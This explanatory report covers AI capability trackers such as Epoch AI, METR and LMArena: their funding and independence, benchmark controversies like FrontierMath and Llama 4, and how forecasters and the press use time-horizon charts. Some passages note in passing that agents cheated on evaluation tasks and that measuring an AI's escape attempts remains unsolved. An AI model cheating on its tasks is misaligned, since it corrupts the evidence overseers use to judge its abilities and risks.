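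Mozilla's and Epoch AI's estimates are closer than they look. Their midpoints are two months apart, or a little over 2 index points, while the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone was more than 6 points wide in September. The estimates also compare different sets of models, since Mozilla's leaves out closed Chinese ones.

The measured gap between Chinese models and the leading models can change with the choice of tests, even if the models stay the same. In the fifth version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had recently added, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. If an index averages ten tests equally, replacing a test on which the Chinese model trails by 10 points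 with one on which it trails by 40 widens the overall gap by 3 points.

New tests may show a larger gap because they measure skills that Chinese developers have neglected. Or developers may have had less time to train for the new tests, in which case older tests may have overstated the Chinese models' abilities.

The measured lag also depends on release dates. It grows by a month every month until a new Chinese model comes out, then falls abruptly. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Part of the lag could therefore reflect a shortage of chips for serving customers rather than weaker models. American companies such as Anthropic also hold models back for months, so the gap between developers' internal models may be wider than the gap between their public ones, unless Chinese companies wait just as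 long.

### The world frontier and the distance between countries

These gaps probably distort estimates of the world frontier only slightly. Chinese data centers are unlikely to break Epoch AI's size records. By March 2026, Huawei had sold Ascend 910C chips equivalent to about 690,000 H100s in total, and a single site holding all of them would still be smaller than Colossus 2. On the capabilities index, even the top of Qwen3-Max's wide interval was almost 5 points below the leading model's score in September.

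Errors in the Chinese figures have little effect on estimates of the world's total computing capacity. Huawei shipped about 3% of the computing that Epoch AI counted in the last quarter of 2025, so doubling its figure would raise the total by about 3%. Nvidia's revenue already includes smuggled chips, and cloud providers' purchases already include rented ones. Counting these chips correctly would change each country's share of the total, but not the total itself.

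Price series may be an exception. If the cheapest model to reach a given score is a Chinese one that nobody has tested, prices have fallen faster than the series shows.

The distance between countries is far less certain. If Chinese companies rent nearly 9 million H100-equivalents, they have several times the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated, and the American lead in computing is much smaller than a count by location or owner suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the lead of American companies over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. By that reasoning, a nine-month lag would allow a slowdown three times as long as a three-month lag would, and current tests cannot reliably distinguish the two.

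## Who funds the trackers and how independent they are

Many tracker figures depend on judgement calls, such as how to score a run in which an agent cheated or which chips a Chinese data center uses. Readers cannot reproduce most of these judgements, so they have to trust the people who made them. Trust is harder if the tracker needs something from the companies it measures. Some trackers take AI companies' money, some need access to unreleased models and internal data, and most hire from the same small pool as the companies do.

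### Who pays

Epoch AI publishes a list of its donations of $70,000 or more. The listed donations total about $50 million since June 2022, and 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost as large as all its earlier ones together. Epoch AI depends far more on this donor than on any AI company client.

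Epoch AI says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it also sells research and consulting. Since 2024 it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, with investors such as Bridgewater Associates, and with the EU AI Office. It names these partners but doesn't give the fees. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it would have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This gives it a financial interest in an industry it measures, for example by estimating Nvidia's sales, but because its portfolio is diversified, it has little to gain from any single estimate.

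METR has stricter rules about money. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it uses large numbers of free tokens from them for evaluations and for general research and engineering. Its money comes from donations, from sources including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and from a small contract with the European AI Office.

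METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier forum post that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. It can afford to, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

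Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles that sum to reach $142 million a year. Commitments can cover several years, so this figure is not METR's annual budget. The article repeats writer Kevin Bass's claim that METR's money ultimately comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company, a stake that could be worth more than $7 billion. Protos did not check Bass's claim. METR's list of funders names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's Good Ventures foundation, though it includes pooled funds and "many others".

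Moskovitz's link to Epoch AI is much more direct, because he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Bass that the Anthropic shares did not go to his organisation. Even if they had, a donor's stake in the company would not show that anyone changed an estimate to suit it.

The other two big trackers also have commercial ties. Past editions of the Stanford AI Index listed Google and OpenAI among their supporting partners. Artificial Analysis is a private company that sells subscriptions and commissioned tests to customers that include AI developers. Its founders have said nobody can pay for a place in its public rankings.

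### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is the best-known case of a tracker taking a developer's money. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark from Epoch AI, which paid mathematicians to write the problems. Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, because its contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model.

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model had scored above 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark the same day, according to AIChief's *Epoch AI Criticized for Delayed Disclosure of OpenAI Funding*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that OpenAI was funding the work. By 19 January, when Eulerpool's *Transparency in AI Research* (2025) appeared, criticism of the delayed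 disclosure had spread on social media.

Critics worried more about OpenAI's access than about the money. OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. A developer can honor that agreement and still benefit from the access by trying several training methods and keeping the one that does best on the problems. Its final score is then partly a result of that choice.

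The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing per question, and Epoch AI used a newer and larger set of problems. But the 25% was a poor guide to how well the released model performed.

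In June 2025, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that it had told contributors about OpenAI's involvement only if they explicitly asked. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) also acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. Sevilla promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them, tell all contributors who was paying, and name the funders of each benchmark on release.

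OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. Two are public and Epoch AI kept 20 private, which leaves 28 that only OpenAI can study. Comparing a model's results on the 28 and the 20 is a simple test for unfair advantage, but a weak one. If a model could really solve half of each group, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.25 ÷ 28 + 0.25 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15

Chance could plausibly explain a gap smaller than about 29 percentage points, so a modest advantage for OpenAI's models could go unnoticed.

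OpenAI remains a client of Epoch AI. In 2026 the two worked together on an audit of FrontierMath's data and on software that checks solutions to open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but in that case Epoch AI kept full rights to the index, so it can change the benchmarks and publish the scores without asking Google.

### METR's access to companies

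METR cannot study unreleased models without their developers' permission. The terms have improved since its first tests.

| Work | What the company could keep from the public |
|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Everything, under non-disclosure agreements |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | Non-public evidence that the company did not approve for release, but with no editorial control |
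| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Only narrow categories, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

Anthropic announced the access in the last row on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can redact information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that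 does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic made the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment under the older terms. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish described that work as separate from the new arrangement. The new terms would be a real improvement if applying them to that assessment would have kept in most of what Anthropic removed. They might not have done so, because much of the evidence on why research sped up could count as architecture details, which Anthropic could still remove.

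Critics doubt that access on these terms can make METR a check on Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also raises the staffing problem in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and some documents to go unread. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

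An evaluator that fears losing access could also soften its findings without being told to. METR's record so far is some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR wider access. But Anthropic is only one company, and it had publicly promised to bring in evaluators. Its response also doesn't show what would happen if METR recommended stopping a profitable release.

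### People who move between trackers and companies

Trackers also have professional and personal ties to the companies. Epoch AI's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start the safety organisation Apollo Research. Jack Clark works at Anthropic and still sits on the AI Index's steering committee.

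Barnes said one of METR's difficulties is that it has to hire people who could work at AI companies. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors during the assessment there, and the co-author declined. METR disclosed this and now requires anyone in that position to withdraw from the project. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes political attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much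 good as possible and has long funded work on AI risk. Shared beliefs could affect which questions an evaluator asks, even one with no financial stake in the answer.

METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot deal with evaluators' hopes of future access. These are gaps in the rules rather than examples of misconduct. METR's new policy already covers pending job offers.

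### LMArena and its private tests

LMArena, a website that ranks models by popular vote, provides the clearest case of a misleading published number. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site then finds the ratings *R* that best fit all the votes, using the formula

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

Only differences between ratings matter. A model should win 64% of votes against a rival it leads by 100 points, and 53% against one it leads by 20. Distinguishing a 20-point lead from chance takes about 1,200 votes between the two models.

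In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, the second highest on the site. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it did not release. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, that version ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not followed its policy as LMArena understood it, and changed its rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let some developers test several unreleased models, withdraw the weaker ones and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all LMArena vote data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use this data to tune their models to voters'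 preferences.

Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would on average score about 13 points, or two standard errors, above its true rating. Fresh votes after release would remove this gain, because it comes from chance. But if the developer releases a variant that voters prefer for its style, that variant would keep its advantage.

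LMArena replied that it had publicly described its policy on pre-release tests in March 2024, that developers could decide how many models to submit, and that the study contained factual errors. The first point is a fair defence against the charge of secrecy, but readers who saw only the published ratings still could not know how many variants each developer had tried.

LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company and raised $100 million in May 2025, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment office. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million. It also sells evaluations to AI developers, so it earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

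No comparable case is publicly known for METR's time horizons or the ECI. None of the four leading models in the September ECI data came from Google, so Google's funding did not put its models at the top. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is hard to use as evidence of bias, because Anthropic might have preferred either a faster or a slower result. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors like fast progress, but its chief executive was also calling for a slower pace. Even if there were a small bias, the redactions would hide it from outsiders.

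### How financial auditors compare

Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, and SE Gyges compares METR with accountants. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with that of an outside auditor of a US-listed company.

| | Financial auditor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The audited company | Donors, though Anthropic provides tokens, hardware and office space |
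| Shares in the company | Forbidden for the firm and the audit team | None, according to METR |
| Job offers | Staff who discuss a job with the company must leave the audit | Staff with an offer must withdraw, under the new policy |
| Ending the arrangement | The company must report the change publicly and hire another auditor | Anthropic can withdraw access, which it gives voluntarily |
| Standard for the work | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | No settled method |

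METR is stricter about payment than financial auditors are, and payment is the usual reason to doubt an evaluator's independence. But Anthropic can keep operating without a favourable report from METR, or any report at all. An auditor who cannot see a listed company's records can refuse to approve its accounts, which causes the company serious trouble with regulators and investors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, but that rule gives them no comparable power.

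Laws could give outside evaluators power more easily than they could supply standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues in a personal capacity that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Until researchers have one, two honest evaluators with the same access could reach different conclusions, and readers would need to see the evidence to choose between them.

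## How forecasters use tracker data

Most people who publish AI timelines start by extrapolating a tracker's data. They also convert one tracker's units into another's and bet on the figures trackers will publish next. In each case, errors in the tracker's data carry over into the forecast.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, publishes one of the most detailed models of this kind. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. If a new technique halves the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute doubles. The modellers convert effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and every tenfold rise adds the same number of points. In August 2026 their simulation started at 161 points and grew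 by 15 points a year.

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows how much effective compute that requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates it in three ways, using METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue.

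The original version used only time horizons. A forecaster decides which 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need and extends METR's trend until it gets there. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives about 4 hours as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so the remaining distance is

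log2(2,000 ÷ 4) ≈ 9 doublings

At METR's 131 days per doubling, that takes 3.2 years, until mid-2029. Requiring three years of work instead of one adds seven months.

The date changes more if the doublings get faster. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, the nine doublings take only 2.2 years and end in mid-2028. The formula then gives an infinite horizon by late 2029, so the date barely changes whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year or three. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead consider this sensitivity to the speedup a serious weakness of the method, because people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up. They are also unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

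They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log2(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. The table keeps the required uplift at 20 and changes the other two inputs.

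| Basis for today's uplift | Uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| Lowest estimate from METR's study of developers | 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

METR thinks its study understates the uplift, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overstate it. A constant exaggeration would distort the doubling time less than the level, but the modellers still corrected the doubling time. Staff answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The modellers lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the capability index.

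The revenue method fits a curve to the leading developer's annualized revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Each forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. A bad guess could throw the forecast off by years. The choice between gross and net accounting matters much less, since a company that reports $100 instead of $80 looks about 1.5 points, or five weeks, further along the curve.

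Each author weights the three methods, and the model combines them. It then simulates how automation speeds up later research. Finally, the authors use their judgement to adjust the results. In August, Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from his model's 70% to 60%, to allow for unknown errors.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's switch to a new task suite had shortened the measured doubling time. The August forecasts were only slightly earlier, and the forecasters judged that AI was progressing 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

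### The update of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. This matches METR's figures, because 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

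The authors now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

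They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress in judging which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
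| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each added point now speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop driven by better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The filtered model is the August model limited to simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate, and it gives the earliest date. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later, because the speedup must then have grown more slowly.

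Filtering treats an uncertain estimate as if it were nearly exact. Suppose the model was right to give a 4% chance to so large a speedup, and that METR would report one with a probability of 60% if it were real and 10% if it were not. The chance that it is real is then

(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

These probabilities are only illustrative, and the 4% was probably too low. Lifland and his co-authors list several ways the model may have been wrong. But a forecaster who trusted the August model at all should not have shifted their forecast all the way to its most extreme futures.

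The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's rough guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused only half, the factor would be about 1.45. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest source of evidence, but Anthropic redacted much of what could settle how much of the acceleration AI caused. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

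Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace.

### Converting index points into hours

For models that METR has not tested or cannot measure well, some forecasters predict the time horizon from the ECI score. Naam reports their rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon:

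horizon of model B = horizon of model A × 2^((ECI of B − ECI of A) ÷ 5)

At 14 points a year, the rule gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. The UK AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months is almost the same, but both figures come from METR's time horizons for largely the same models.

The rule magnifies errors in the index. In September, Claude Fable 5's 90% interval was 6.5 points wide, which becomes a factor of 2.5 in the predicted time horizon. The rule's slope is also uncertain. For a model 15 points ahead of the last one METR measured, the rule gives a horizon eight times as long, but the factor would be 13 if a doubling takes four points and below 6 if it takes six.

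Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made a chart with Anthropic's index, the AECI, and estimated that the most powerful models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. His estimate requires an extra step because AECI scores are not directly comparable to public ECI scores. His range is close to the work week suggested by METR's harder suite in November, but METR's result is better evidence because it comes from long tasks.

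### Settling forecasting questions

Forecasting platforms need an outside source to decide who was right, and they often use trackers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions). It asked what METR's longest 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026, and the experts' median answer was 3.4 hours.

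Claude Mythos Preview passed that level almost eight months early, with an 80% horizon of about 4 hours when METR added it to the chart in May. The best models have improved since. If the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon is probably between 4 and 10 hours, based on the ratios between the two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The median expert forecast was therefore too low, perhaps by a factor of up to three. METR's choice of curve doesn't explain the error, because the other curves METR tried gave recent models longer 80% horizons.

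Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, publishes the criteria for each question in advance, but the answer can still change if a tracker changes its method. For example, a hypothetical question might be whether any model released by August 2025 would reach a 50% horizon of three hours. METR first measured GPT-5 at 138 minutes, so the answer would have been no. In January 2026, METR changed its method and revised the figure to 214 minutes, which would make the answer yes.

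A forecasting question can name the version of the tracker it relies on, but METR stopped using its old suite, so such a question could not be settled for newer models. Rankings can also change between versions. A question on whether o1 or Claude Opus 4 had the higher capability score would have had a different answer in 2025 than after Epoch AI's later refits. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating, so the answer to a question with a 24-hour threshold would depend on the scoring method.

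Forecasting questions sometimes depend on a measuring project that has ended. One of Metaculus' best-known questions is when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal. The organisers stopped holding that contest years ago, so the site's moderators have to judge what would have counted. Forecasters on such questions are partly predicting decisions by the people who run the trackers and the site.

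Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance how much a result would change their estimates. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Assuming that AI systems beat human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median estimate was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Beating people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would change their estimates little, because many already expected top models to saturate it by 2027.

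### Counting the same evidence twice

Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods "independently" gave basically the same date for the Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. The methods use different measurements, but they all feed into one simulation of effective compute, so all three dates move later if growth in computing slows more than the modellers expect. One person also guessed the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

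The table lists the main data behind some of the forecasts in this debate.

| Forecast | From METR | From Epoch AI | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, horizon method | Time horizons | ECI scale | |
| AI Futures, uplift method | Study of developers | ECI scale | Anthropic staff survey |
| AI Futures, revenue method | | ECI scores | Company run rates |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Assessment of Anthropic | Software and public data behind the AECI | Anthropic's internal data |
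| Todd's chart | Time horizons | Software and public data behind the AECI | Anthropic's internal scores |
| Expert panel's 80% horizon | Time horizons settle the question | | Experts' judgement |

Greenblatt's older forecast, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), also used METR's time horizons. He judged that AI had improved only somewhat faster than before, because the horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. According to METR's February 2026 report, a METR researcher had published a timelines model. That model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so any agreement between the two is partly due to their shared design.

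Counting shared evidence twice can change a forecast a lot. Suppose someone gives a claim a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 3, or 50%. If they see the same evidence again in another group's forecast and treat it as new, the odds become 9 to 3, or 75%.

Most real cases are less extreme, because the second source adds something. If the other group's own analysis multiplies the odds by 1.5, the correct odds are 4.5 to 3, a probability of 60%. Someone who reads METR's November assessment, then the AI Futures update, then a news article about both has seen one investigation of one company, plus some modelling.

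OpenAI's and Google's records of their agents' work are a better check because they do not depend on METR's tasks or Epoch AI's index.

### Testing the extrapolations on real work

Naam compares these company records with the 80% horizons predicted from ECI scores. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes for real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's 9 minutes. By his figures, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

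A factor of 33 equals five doublings, or 1.8 years at METR's pace. METR and *AI 2027* had expected some gap, because experts work faster than METR's contractors. Even a tenfold difference in speed would explain only about 1.2 years of it and leave seven months unexplained.

The gap is also smaller at a lower success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably between two and three hours. If METR's estimate of a work week for Astra is also a 50% horizon, it is about 13 to 20 times as long. Ambiguous requests and broken tools cause failures even on short tasks, which shortens an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one.

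Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published months before Naam's comparison, estimates that horizons are only two to three times shorter on random internal company tasks than on METR's suite. Naam's figures deserve more weight for OpenAI and Google because they are based on records of what agents did at work, while Redwood's figure is a researcher's estimate. However, Naam's figures do not cover Anthropic, the source of much of the evidence for an acceleration.

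A large gap does not by itself refute the AI Futures forecasts, because a forecaster can allow for it by requiring a longer horizon. Kokotajlo's one-year requirement is 2,000 hours on METR's scale. Divided by 33, that is about 60 hours of OpenAI's real tasks, or a week and a half of work. A company probably wouldn't fire its engineers for an AI that completes only 80% of such tasks. If it wouldn't, the requirement is too low and the date from the horizon method is too early.

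The growth rate matters more than the gap. OpenAI's agents need almost eight doublings to get from a 16-minute horizon to a 60-hour one. At METR's pace they would get there in 2029, about when the simple extrapolation from Mythos Preview reaches a one-year horizon. If real-task horizons double half as fast, they would get there in 2032. Naam's finding of slow growth at OpenAI supports the later date, but it covers only four months, and changes in what researchers delegate could have hidden some of the progress.

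## How trend charts reach and shape public beliefs

Forecasters usually read a tracker's figures together with its documentation. Most other people see only a chart in a news article or social media post. METR's time-horizon chart has probably reached more of them than any other. Transformer reports that Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

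### How the wording changed

METR's launch post worded the paper's forecast more loosely than the abstract did. According to the abstract of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), within five years AI will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results generalise to real software work. In the post, published on 19 March 2025, METR concluded that AI would carry out "month-long projects" by the end of the decade if the trend continued, omitting both the word "software" and the condition about real work. The paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference under a narrower title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

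Posts on social media went further that spring. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that none of the tweets he had seen considered that a graph about software might not apply to other kinds of thinking. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reported that many people took the study as confirmation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can replace most workers, would arrive within five years. In July, METR announced broadly similar growth rates on nine other benchmarks, though the horizons differed more than a hundredfold between benchmarks. Orban (2025) reproduces a post quoting this announcement, whose writer claimed a doubling every four months and advised readers to show the chart to anyone with "Exponential Slope Blindness".

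Investors used the chart too. *2026*, an essay for company founders by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, extrapolated a seven-month doubling time to agents that "work reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take experts a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century. The essay gives no success rate, but it puts the agents of early 2026 at about 30 minutes, far below the 50% horizon of about five hours that METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5, so the firm probably started from 80% horizons. In that case, agents that "work reliably" would still fail one task in five. A century of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is more than 6,000 times as long as the longest task METR had tested.

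On 9 February 2026 Matt Shumer published an essay, "Something Big Is Happening", that cited METR's doubling times. VibeCodeHQ reports that it got tens of millions of impressions within a day, though impressions count appearances on a screen, not readers. Later that month METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Sky News reported that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The Sky report, reproduced in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), did not explain the 50% success rate until much further down.

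By April the chart was the subject of a New York Times feature. The Indian Express reprinted it as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and The Star reprinted it too. The feature repeated the half-joke that the chart was "holding up the global stock market" and linked the chart to the hundreds of billions of dollars companies had spent on chips and data centers. Companies had other reasons to spend, such as fast-growing revenue, so the link is hard to test.

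The evidence for policy reports is more indirect. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip's newsletter explainer for policymakers, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI capabilities and risks. The explainer projects that AI will complete year-long tasks in 2031, three years before Sequoia Capital's projected date. Most of this gap arises because Sequoia starts from 30-minute tasks and the explainer starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour tasks, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or 32 months at seven months per doubling.

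### Common misreadings

A horizon measures how long tasks take people, but many readers take the chart's vertical axis for the time an AI can work without help. The New York Times feature, for example, introduced the chart with the question of how long agents "could work before getting stuck". This misreading comes first in Thomas Kwa's list of misinterpretations, which METR (2026) published in January 2026.

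Developers also publish the other quantity, so the two are easy to confuse. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same period, had a horizon of about five hours. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict.

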